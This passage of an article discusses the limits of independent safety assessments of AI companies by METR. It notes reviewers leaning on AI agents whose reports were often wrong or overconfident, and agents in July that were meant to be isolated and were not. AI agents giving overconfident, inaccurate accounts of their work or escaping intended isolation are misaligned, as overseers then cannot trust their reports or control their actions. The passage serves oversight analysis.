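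The criticism matters for gross errors because employees often know about undocumented shortcuts. An inspector who may speak only to people the builder has approved can still find a badly designed beam, but is less likely to hear that someone skipped an inspection.

The review of the Hugging Face attack shows another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site. They had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

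METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which could help address the lack of a shared method by making the two companies' results easier to compare. But if METR overlooks a type of failure at one company, it may well overlook it at the other. Using several evaluators with different expertise, as the open letter requests, would reduce that risk, provided they don't all depend on similar AI tools.

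The assessments also have a gap in coverage. METR's work at Anthropic can cover incidents and safety practices, but ITPro's account of the four assessments at OpenAI is mainly about how models behave and whether the company would detect misbehaviour. It mentions no check that test environments are properly isolated, although the agents in July were supposed to be isolated and were not.
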